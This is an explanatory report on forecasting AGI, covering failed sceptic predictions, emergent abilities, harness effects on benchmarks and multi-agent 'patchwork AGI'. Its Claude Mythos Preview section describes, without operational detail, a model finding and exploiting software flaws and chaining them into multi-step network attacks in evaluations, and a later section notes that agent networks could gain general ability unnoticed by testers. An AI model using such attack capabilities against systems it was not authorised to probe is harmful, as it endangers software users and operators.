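In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds that evolution is a physical process that produced people who use language. If no physical process could do this in a feasible time, human language would be an almost impossibly lucky accident. This argument is a good reply to broad claims that human-level intelligence is intractable, but it doesn't address the theorem directly, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour.

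Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Until then, the theorem gives no reason to change a forecast.

### Which predictions have failed

Several of the sceptics' more concrete predictions have failed. Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. If the title was a prediction that progress would stall, it was wrong, since Epoch AI's index shows progress speeding up in 2024.

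In 2025 some sceptics expected models to improve little at long, independent computer work, because no collection of such work is nearly as large as the text on the internet. METR's 50% time horizon then rose from one hour to at least 16 hours in 13 months. Sceptics had also cited the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are easy for people, as evidence that models can't deal with anything new. When ARC Prize released a third version in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory features OpenAI designed.

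Many analysts also expected progress to slow in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models had come from running them for longer on each problem, and developers couldn't afford to keep increasing that time at the same rate. But Epoch AI's index kept rising about as fast as before. 80,000 Hours had said this might happen, because developers have so far found a new way to use more computing power when an old one stopped producing gains.

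Other claims have held up better. The forum essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* says that language models have made no progress on hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation or reliability. This is hard to reconcile with METR's results on reliability, but more plausible for data efficiency and for continual learning, where 80,000 Hours saw little visible progress in 2025. METR's November 2026 finding that models remain weak where success requires judgement also supports the sceptics.

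LeCun still says that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Only AGI itself could refute this claim, so the lack of a refutation so far is weak evidence that he is right. Narrower predictions that could have failed by now are more informative, and their record is mixed.

### Uneven abilities

If models have to learn many skills separately, they will reach expert level in different skills at different times. In 2023 Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues called this pattern the "jagged technological frontier" after an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. Sarma and colleagues report that when tasks were within GPT-4's abilities, consultants using it completed more of them and did them better than consultants without it. When tasks were beyond its abilities, consultants using it did substantially worse. On this view, there is no single date when AI will reach human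 level.

One reply is that "all tasks at expert level" is still well defined. If Tᵢ is the year in which AI reaches expert level at task i, then

AGI date = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Under this definition, AGI arrives only when AI masters the last required skill, however early it masters the others. For example, if AI mastered programming in 2027, contract drafting in 2028, financial analysis in 2030, and choosing good research questions in 2045, AGI would arrive in 2045.

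The reply works if the list of tasks is fixed and every task has an agreed test, but both conditions are hard to meet. When software becomes cheap, people ask for new kinds of software, and programmers' work changes. Adding these new tasks to the list could keep moving the date. Keeping the 2026 list would avoid this, but by 2045 it might describe jobs that no longer exist. Experts also disagree about what counts as expert performance at tasks such as choosing research questions.

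Even with a perfect list, an "all tasks" forecast depends heavily on whether skills arrive together. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with a 95% chance of being automatable by 2035. If a single breakthrough would make them all automatable, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 95%. If the tasks are independent, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every task and still give very different odds of AGI. Evidence that skills transfer would support the higher figure. If training on programming also improves a model's legal work and planning, its skills probably share a common cause.

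The date when AI masters the last required skill may also matter little in practice. In the example above, AI could transform office work by 2030, 15 years before it met the definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition avoids some of this problem by requiring AI to do only 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Uneven progress across skills is therefore a good objection to treating AGI as a single moment, but it doesn't rule out early dates for narrower milestones such as the automated coder.

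### Ability and economic impact

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its abilities improve quickly. Companies have to redesign their work, regulators have to approve new uses, and someone has to accept liability for mistakes. Physical industries also need new machines and buildings.

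Early studies support this view. Sarma and colleagues cite research in Denmark that found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. In METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools, programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Cost can also be a barrier. According to 80,000 Hours, some AI agents have cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer.

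By 2026 AI adoption was growing quickly, but its effects on profits and output were more limited. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. According to MIT Sloan (September 2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

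A simple calculation shows how such a gap could arise. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. Output then rises by a factor of

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) = 1.3

Even if AI wrote the code instantly, output would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to use it.

The best reply is that AGI would do much of the remaining 64% as well. People who expect rapid change, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argue that highly capable systems could adapt to each workplace and solve their own deployment problems. The productivity figures for today's tools would then be of little use in predicting AGI's effects. Some steps, such as running a two-year clinical trial or building a factory, would still take time however capable the AI was.

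New companies could provide evidence because they have no old routines to replace. If firms built around AI grow much faster than established ones, reorganisation is the main obstacle and competition may remove it. If they run into the same limits, Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger. Weak national productivity figures can't settle the question because, as Sarma and colleagues note, both sides expect a delay between adopting a major technology and seeing its benefits.

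This objection applies to forecasts of AI's impact and has little bearing on when AGI will first exist. But the two are connected, because developers need revenue or investment to pay for larger training runs.

### Forecasts that affect what they predict

Developers benefit when investors and employees believe that AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies spending the most on AI are often the ones giving the earliest dates, so their spending and their forecasts aren't independent evidence that AGI is near. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind a competitor, even if it doesn't believe that AGI is near.

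Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Moore's law is the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. The industry came to use the prediction as a schedule, and from the 1990s it published joint roadmaps based on it. Equipment makers developed tools for the next generation of chips, and chip companies designed products assuming the tools would be ready. A company that planned for slower progress risked losing its customers.

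AGI forecasts could work in the same way by attracting money and researchers. The compute model behind Biological Anchors can be used to estimate the effect. In the earlier example, spending tripled every year and effective compute grew 15-fold. If investors were less optimistic and only doubled their spending each year, effective compute would grow tenfold, and a 10,000-fold gap would take about seven months longer to close. A 10-billion-fold gap would take about 18 months longer. Belief could speed up AGI noticeably, but it couldn't make up for a missing ability or a wrong estimate of how much compute AGI requires.

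A forecast can be true even if the forecaster has an interest in it. Moore's law, for example, held for decades partly because people believed in it. But a forecaster's interests are a reason to give the forecast less weight as evidence. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Someone who gave near-term AGI a 30% chance before the announcement should raise that only to 33% afterward. If a more neutral forecaster had a 60% chance of saying the same thing if AGI were near and a 20% chance if it weren't, the estimate should rise to 56%.

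Sceptics have interests too. LeCun promotes a competing design, and van Rooij and colleagues want to reclaim AI as a tool for cognitive science, so checking dated predictions is better than guessing at motives. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026 Anthropic put the share of its own merged code at over 80%. He was right about the direction, but his date was too early even for a company that uses AI heavily. Anthropic also predicted in March 2025 that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, which can be checked soon.

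Public forecasts don't simply follow the companies' claims. In January 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Over the following year, the Metaculus forecast for a general AI system moved from July 2031 to November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. By July 2026 it had moved earlier, to October 2032.

A forecast can also delay the event it predicts, if governments or developers slow AI development in response. Investors may lose patience too. 80,000 Hours expects 2028 to 2032 to be a decisive period, because by then AI will be using so much of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff that it can't keep expanding at the current rate. If investors aren't convinced by then that AI can replace human labour on a large scale, investment may stop growing and progress would probably slow.

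## Abilities that training did not aim at

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". As a result, models develop some abilities that nobody aimed for. Researchers have argued since 2022 about the separate question of whether anyone could have predicted these abilities.

### How predicting text produces specific skills

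Pretraining has no separate goal for arithmetic, but being able to add can still lower a model's loss. Suppose the training text contains "48 plus 76 is 124". A model that can predict only that a three-digit number comes next might give "124" a probability of 1 in 900, for a loss of 6.8 on that number. A model that can add might give it a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.1.

Learning any one skill lowers a model's average loss very little. If one word in a million is the answer to a sum, learning to add lowers the average loss by only 0.0000067. A model therefore tends to learn common patterns such as grammar first, and a developer who watches only the average loss won't see when the model learns to add.

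OpenAI's GPT-3 provided the best-known early example of a skill that came from text prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that the model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as English words followed by their French translations, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. Before this, developers had usually needed thousands of examples and a further round of training for each new task.

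*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) suggests why training a model to predict text might also teach it to learn from examples in its prompt. Most documents stay on one subject. For example, someone reading a list of countries and their capitals can predict the fourth line better after working out from the first three what kind of list it is. A model that learns to make this inference will also make it when a user's prompt looks like a list. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset in which documents stay on one subject, and two kinds of neural network trained on it both learned from examples in their prompts.

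GPT-3 could also do arithmetic. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition problem right, 80% of three-digit ones and about a quarter of four-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so memory can't explain the result. Some of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was calculating. In another test, GPT-3 had to remove random punctuation from the middle of words. It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction and 67% with examples. It could almost never spell a word backwards.

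GPT-3 could learn from prompts and add numbers, although OpenAI did not train it to do either. In-context learning was not a chance discovery, because researchers had already noticed it in GPT-2, a smaller model. Brown and colleagues expected the ability to grow with scale and trained GPT-3 to test that hypothesis. On most tasks, performance improved fairly smoothly from their smallest model to their largest. Arithmetic improved less smoothly, and the second-largest model still solved only half of the two-digit addition problems and fewer than 10% of the problems in every test with longer numbers.

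### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such exceptions and defined emergent abilities strictly, as those that appear only in larger models and that nobody could have extrapolated from smaller ones. On a graph of test scores against training compute, the line for such an ability stays near zero, or near the score for guessing, then rises steeply.

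One graph by Wei and colleagues shows models' scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until about 10²³ FLOPs, at 68 billion parameters. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task. Wei and colleagues say that better data, for example, could lower it.

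Another graph shows Word in Context, a test in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's scores stayed flat as the model grew, and even the largest version did no better than guessing when it had one example in its prompt. Brown and colleagues thought the cause might be GPT-3's design or its training objective, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a larger model of the same general type as GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute. It scored well above chance without the suggested change in design.

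### The measurement objection

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has L steps, every step must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent,

chance of completing the task = p^L

The table shows the result for a task with 30 steps.

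| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 97% |

Raising accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.99 raises success on the whole task from 4% to 74%. The improvement down the table looks steady to a researcher who counts wrong steps, but looks like a new ability to one who counts completed tasks. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At an accuracy of 0.80 per step, a test of 100 tasks has an 88% chance of recording no successes, and the researcher may conclude that the ability is absent.

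Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores improved smoothly with model size when they counted how many parts of each answer were wrong instead of requiring the whole answer to be right. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

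Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps without any long sequence of steps. If a question has two options and a model's probability for the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the model's mark changes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under either multiple-choice or exact-match grading. The jumps they examined in LaMDA's results disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. They also deliberately created a jump by counting an image classifier as successful only if it labelled every image in a set correctly.

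The objection explains many of the graphs without supposing that a model changed fundamentally between two sizes, but the jumps still matter. A customer who needs a 30-step tax filing can't use one with three errors, so a model with 0.90 accuracy per step is nearly useless to them, while one with 0.99 may be worth paying for. The same is true of someone who wants to do harm with a 30-step plan. Completed tasks are therefore often the right thing to count, though they are a poor basis for extrapolation.

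Even when accuracy per step improves smoothly, success on the whole task can still be hard to forecast. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will have an accuracy per step of 0.98, plus or minus 0.01. Its success rate on the 30-step task could then be anywhere from 40% to 74%. The developer also has to know which steps the task requires and whether a mistake in one makes mistakes in others more likely.

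Schaeffer and colleagues say their paper doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the paper had not refuted the idea. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring problem in 2022. They found that on six tasks the loss improved in small models whose scores were flat, which supports the objection. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because it didn't explain why the quality of intermediate steps rises suddenly.

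Du and colleagues tested the objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They plotted models' results on two multiple-choice exams against pretraining loss at many points during training. Accuracy was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and then it improved. The probability of the right answer and the Brier score followed the same pattern, although both are continuous, so strict scoring can't fully explain the pattern on these exams.

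A task may really become possible all at once if it requires several separate skills. Schaeffer and colleagues credit this idea to Michaud and colleagues and call it "a very interesting hypothesis". If a task needs five skills and a model has four, its answers may be no better than guesses until it learns the fifth. Each skill could arrive on a predictable schedule, but to predict when the model could do the task, a developer would have to know that it needs all five.

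A claim of emergence is more convincing if the jump in performance remains when researchers change the scoring method and the prompts, a check that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends. The jump should also remain when they separate easy questions from hard ones, because mixing the two can create a false threshold. The best evidence is a change inside the network that explains the new behaviour.

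### Sudden changes inside networks

Researchers have found such a change in the case of in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that look back at earlier words and copy information from them. Suppose a story introduces "Mr Okafor" and later contains the word "Mr" again. A pair of heads can work together to predict what follows:

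1. The first head attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "Okafor" now carries the information that it followed "Mr".
2. The second head, called an induction head, searches for an earlier word that followed "Mr". It finds "Okafor" and makes it more likely as the next word.

The method works for any pair of words, including pairs that never appeared in the training data. It needs at least two layers, because the second head uses the first one's output.

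Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models as they trained. In every size of model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and most of the model's in-context learning appeared in the same period. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement in in-context learning shifted by the same amount. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence is only a correlation, so other mechanisms may produce much of their in-context learning.

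The scoring objection doesn't apply to this result because Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning on a continuous scale, by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token (a word or word fragment) of a passage than on the 50th. But an ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable. This change happened early in training in one model after another, so anyone who had seen it a few times could have predicted the next one.

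Smaller experiments also suggest that abrupt changes can be real. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) confirms that a sudden fall in loss coincides with the formation of induction heads. It also describes first-layer heads that helped reduce the loss early in training but no longer mattered by the end, so the network had replaced one method with another. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training.

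In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and learns the general rule much later. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around after 97 numbers, as a clock does after 12 hours. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of all possible problems and kept the other half for testing. It answered nearly all of its training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. On the test problems, it barely improved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to do equally well.

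In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues later analysed a network that had learned this kind of addition by treating numbers as rotations around a circle. They found that this method had developed gradually over a long period, while memorised answers kept the test score low. The score jumped when the network dropped those answers. Measuring the rotation method directly would have revealed the developing ability before the jump.

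That gives some hope of early warning, but Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished method before they could measure its growth. Nobody could do that for a dangerous ability that no model has yet. Grokking may also matter less in large language models, because the experiments repeated a small set of examples thousands of times, whereas pretraining uses far more text and repeats much of it only a few times.

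### Predicting a particular ability

Some of the unpredictability comes from chance. Training begins with random parameters and presents the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small models of several sizes, varying only the seed among models of the same size. On some tasks the results fell into two groups, with some models learning the general rule and others failing. The share of successful runs changed gradually with size, rather than every larger model being slightly better than the smaller ones.

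This can produce an apparent jump when researchers train only one model of each size. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. Researchers who train one model at each size have a 63% chance of seeing a single switch from failure to success, even though the chances rise steadily. The largest models are too expensive to train repeatedly, so developers usually see only one result for each. Even a perfect forecast could then give only the odds that the next model will have a particular ability. Zhao and colleagues mostly used artificial tasks, and it's unclear how much random seeds matter for broad skills such as programming.

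Developers can predict a large model's average loss much better than its score on a particular task. Wei and colleagues note that the relationship between scale and loss has held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers could therefore predict the loss first, then use smaller models to work out what task score goes with that loss. Du and colleagues' results support the second step in one respect, because the exam scores they measured depended on whether the loss had passed a certain value. But nobody knows that value until someone has trained a model that passes it, so the method can predict an ability only after one model has already gained it.

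There is also evidence that pretraining loss does not fully measure a model's abilities. On Xie and colleagues' artificial dataset, larger models learned better from their prompts than smaller models with the same pretraining loss. One reason may be that a rare skill hardly affects average loss, as in the earlier addition example.

Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), reviewed published attempts to predict task performance from loss. The simple relationship these predictions usually assume fitted well in only 39% of cases, and small changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that its next model will be better overall but have little idea whether the model will gain a particular ability.

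### Claude Mythos Preview

The most consequential recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic gave selected companies and organisations access through Project Glasswing, which included up to $100 million in free use, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first.

*Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a technical post in which Anthropic says that Claude Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

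Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities, and described them as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible, because a programmer fixing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to work out what triggers it and what the program does next. A long attack also requires planning and recovering from failed attempts, which are skills that help with any long project.

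Some accounts claim more than Anthropic's wording implies. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. A company can train a model to find and repair faulty code, some of which will have security flaws, without intending to make the model good at attacking software. Public text also contains a lot about computer security. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they have only Anthropic's word even for its weaker claim.

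Anthropic had already used the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, to find serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked", according to its post as reproduced in *Claude Mythos preview* (2026), but that model was much less effective at exploiting them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's later account, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the new model's skill at exploiting flaws a "step-change". They were most concerned by its ability to combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack.

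Independent tests found a large improvement too. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of its expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

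The simulation illustrates the measurement objection. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview completed 22, an improvement of a little over a third. However, only Mythos Preview finished any attacks. A defender would care more about finished attacks, but someone trying to predict them should have tracked the number of steps completed.

The institute warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. But the model's performance was still improving at the largest amount of computing the institute allowed, so the results may understate what it could do.

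In May the institute reported that a newer version had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10. Shah writes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that the improvement instead reflects which version was tested. Some early tests used an unfinished version from partway through development, and the stronger version is the one Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April.

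Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index. Most of them measure how well a model exploits flaws that others have found. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But these organisations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, the new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than the tools the project already used.

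### How accidental was it?

If Anthropic's account is right, the ability to carry out attacks was unintended in the narrow sense that nobody set it as a goal. But Anthropic did set out to improve coding, reasoning and autonomy, and if it knew that these skills also help attackers, it would be odd to call the result an accident.

The AI Security Institute had also been tracking AI's security skills since 2023. Its first tests were simple conversations, which it replaced with harder tests as models improved. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. Anyone who followed these results would have expected a model to complete a long simulated attack eventually, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already got halfway through one.

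The timing was harder to foresee than the direction of progress. Someone extending Epoch AI's trend line would have expected this level of skill in about November 2026, seven months after it arrived in April. The confidence interval for the expected date runs from July 2026 to May 2027. An error of that size matters a great deal to companies that need months to update their software.

Claude Mythos Preview therefore doesn't fit the strict definition of an emergent ability very well. Earlier models had weaker forms of the skill, and extrapolation predicted that it would grow but not how fast. Anthropic also noticed what it had made, finding the ability in its own tests and restricting access as a result.

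Cybersecurity is a favourable case for forecasting, though, because governments care about it, success is easy to check, and experts had built tests years before a model could pass them. If nobody has thought to test for an ability, forecasters have no trend to extend.

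## Abilities that come from tools and from groups of agents

A model can gain abilities after its developer finishes training it. An engineer can write a better prompt, connect the model to a search engine, give it a file for notes, or have it write a hundred answers and pick the best. Fine-tuning, which is a little further training, can teach it to use a new tool. These changes cost very little compared with pretraining, so customers and hobbyists can make them too, and the developer's own tests may miss the abilities they add.

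### Measuring gains after training

It is hard to compare a calculator that helps with arithmetic to a prompt that helps with logic. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute C gets a certain score, and a new tool raises that score. They estimated C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the higher score without the tool. Then

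compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools helped Toolformer as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Another example is asking a model to reason step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. On many benchmarks, this helped as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute. It needed no extra training, but each answer took about ten times as much compute.

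After the Biological Anchors report, effective compute grew 10.7-fold per year. At that rate, a 20-fold gain equals about 15 months of progress. This applies only to the tests in question, because more pretraining improves most skills at once, while a calculator doesn't help a model draft contracts. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had to compare published results for different models, so they put little confidence in any single estimate. They also didn't know how much a model would gain from several enhancements together.

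### One model, two scores

Testing the same model on the same tasks with two different harnesses is a cleaner way to measure a harness's effect. ARC Prize did this with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, then reach the goal in few moves. People can solve all the games, and ARC Prize compares the number of moves a model needs with the median for people who completed the same level.

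A game takes many separate requests to the model. With the standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. If it finds that a button rotates a bridge but doesn't note this, it may have to discover it again. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses it when the conversation becomes long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

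| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The two well-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results with each harness and come from different effort settings. Astra scores 34 points higher using the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than using the standard harness at maximum effort. The whole test also cost less with the Provider Adapter at every setting, about $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter, probably because it didn't have to keep working out the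 same things again.

The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a paying customer gets. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar effect that OpenAI had found in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings OpenAI enabled were both for memory, and the model itself didn't change.

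Mixing the two kinds of score exaggerates how much a new model has improved. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the older model's score came from the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 points. The other 37 points came from the change of harness.

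ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program to find paths, then added one for combat and one to predict where patrols would go. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, and doesn't claim that any of the scores qualify Astra as AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

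### AGI as a network of agents

An engineer can also connect a model to other models. In 2019 Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many coordinated AI services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) builds on his idea. It defines AGI as AI that can perform any task people routinely perform, and suggests that a network of agents might meet this definition before any single agent does. The paper calls such a network a "patchwork AGI".

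Agents in the network would delegate work to one another. Suppose a client asks for a financial report that no single agent can produce. One agent takes the request and asks a second to search for company filings and market news. A third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trend. The first agent then combines the results into a report.

Cost would encourage agents to specialise. The strongest general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Harnesses add to this specialisation, because a harness built for legal research may make a model worse at other work. Agents need a way to find and use one another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues point to shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange messages.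 In a market, agents could also buy skills they lack.

General ability could appear in such a network gradually or suddenly. Suppose ten agents can each do a different tenth of all office tasks at expert level. If a program assigns tasks to agents at random, the network completes 10% of them. If a better program always picks the right agent, the network completes all of them, although no agent has improved. Tomašev and colleagues give a new program for distributing tasks as one possible cause of a sudden change. They also think a network might not need a central coordinator if agents can find one another directly.

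This could happen without anyone noticing, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that regularly solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. A network that included people could be harder to classify, but they would still count it as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if it set its own goals and hired people only for physical or highly specialised jobs.

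They describe a possible future network and expect its growth to depend partly on how cheaply businesses can connect agents. The hypothesis also assumes that a group can do much more than its best member, an assumption researchers have begun to test.

### What a group adds to its best member

Small error rates add up over a long task whether one agent or several do the work, but a group can also lose information at each handover. If the third agent in the financial example reports a company's revenue but leaves out the footnote that half of it came from a one-off sale, the fourth agent will find a trend that isn't there.

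Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this loss mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't tell its reader more about the answer than the full material would. But this guarantees an advantage only if the single agent makes perfect use of everything it sees. Models often overlook details in long texts, so a good summary may help in practice.

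Tran and Kiela compared single agents with five kinds of group on questions that require several facts to answer. The members of each group shared a budget of reasoning tokens equal to the single agent's. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, and debates, the best kind of group, averaged 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, debates scored 37.0% and single agents 29.0%, but that is too few tokens for any useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela also found that Gemini's budget setting doesn't control computation reliably, which can make groups look better than they are.

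Groups also cost more to run as they grow. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on each reads what all the others wrote in the previous round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate answers from one agent. Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single question and answer. If r is 0.5, a two-round debate costs as much as 20 separate answers with five agents, 5,150 with 100 agents, and about 722,000 with 1,200 agents. A large group therefore can't have every member read everything.

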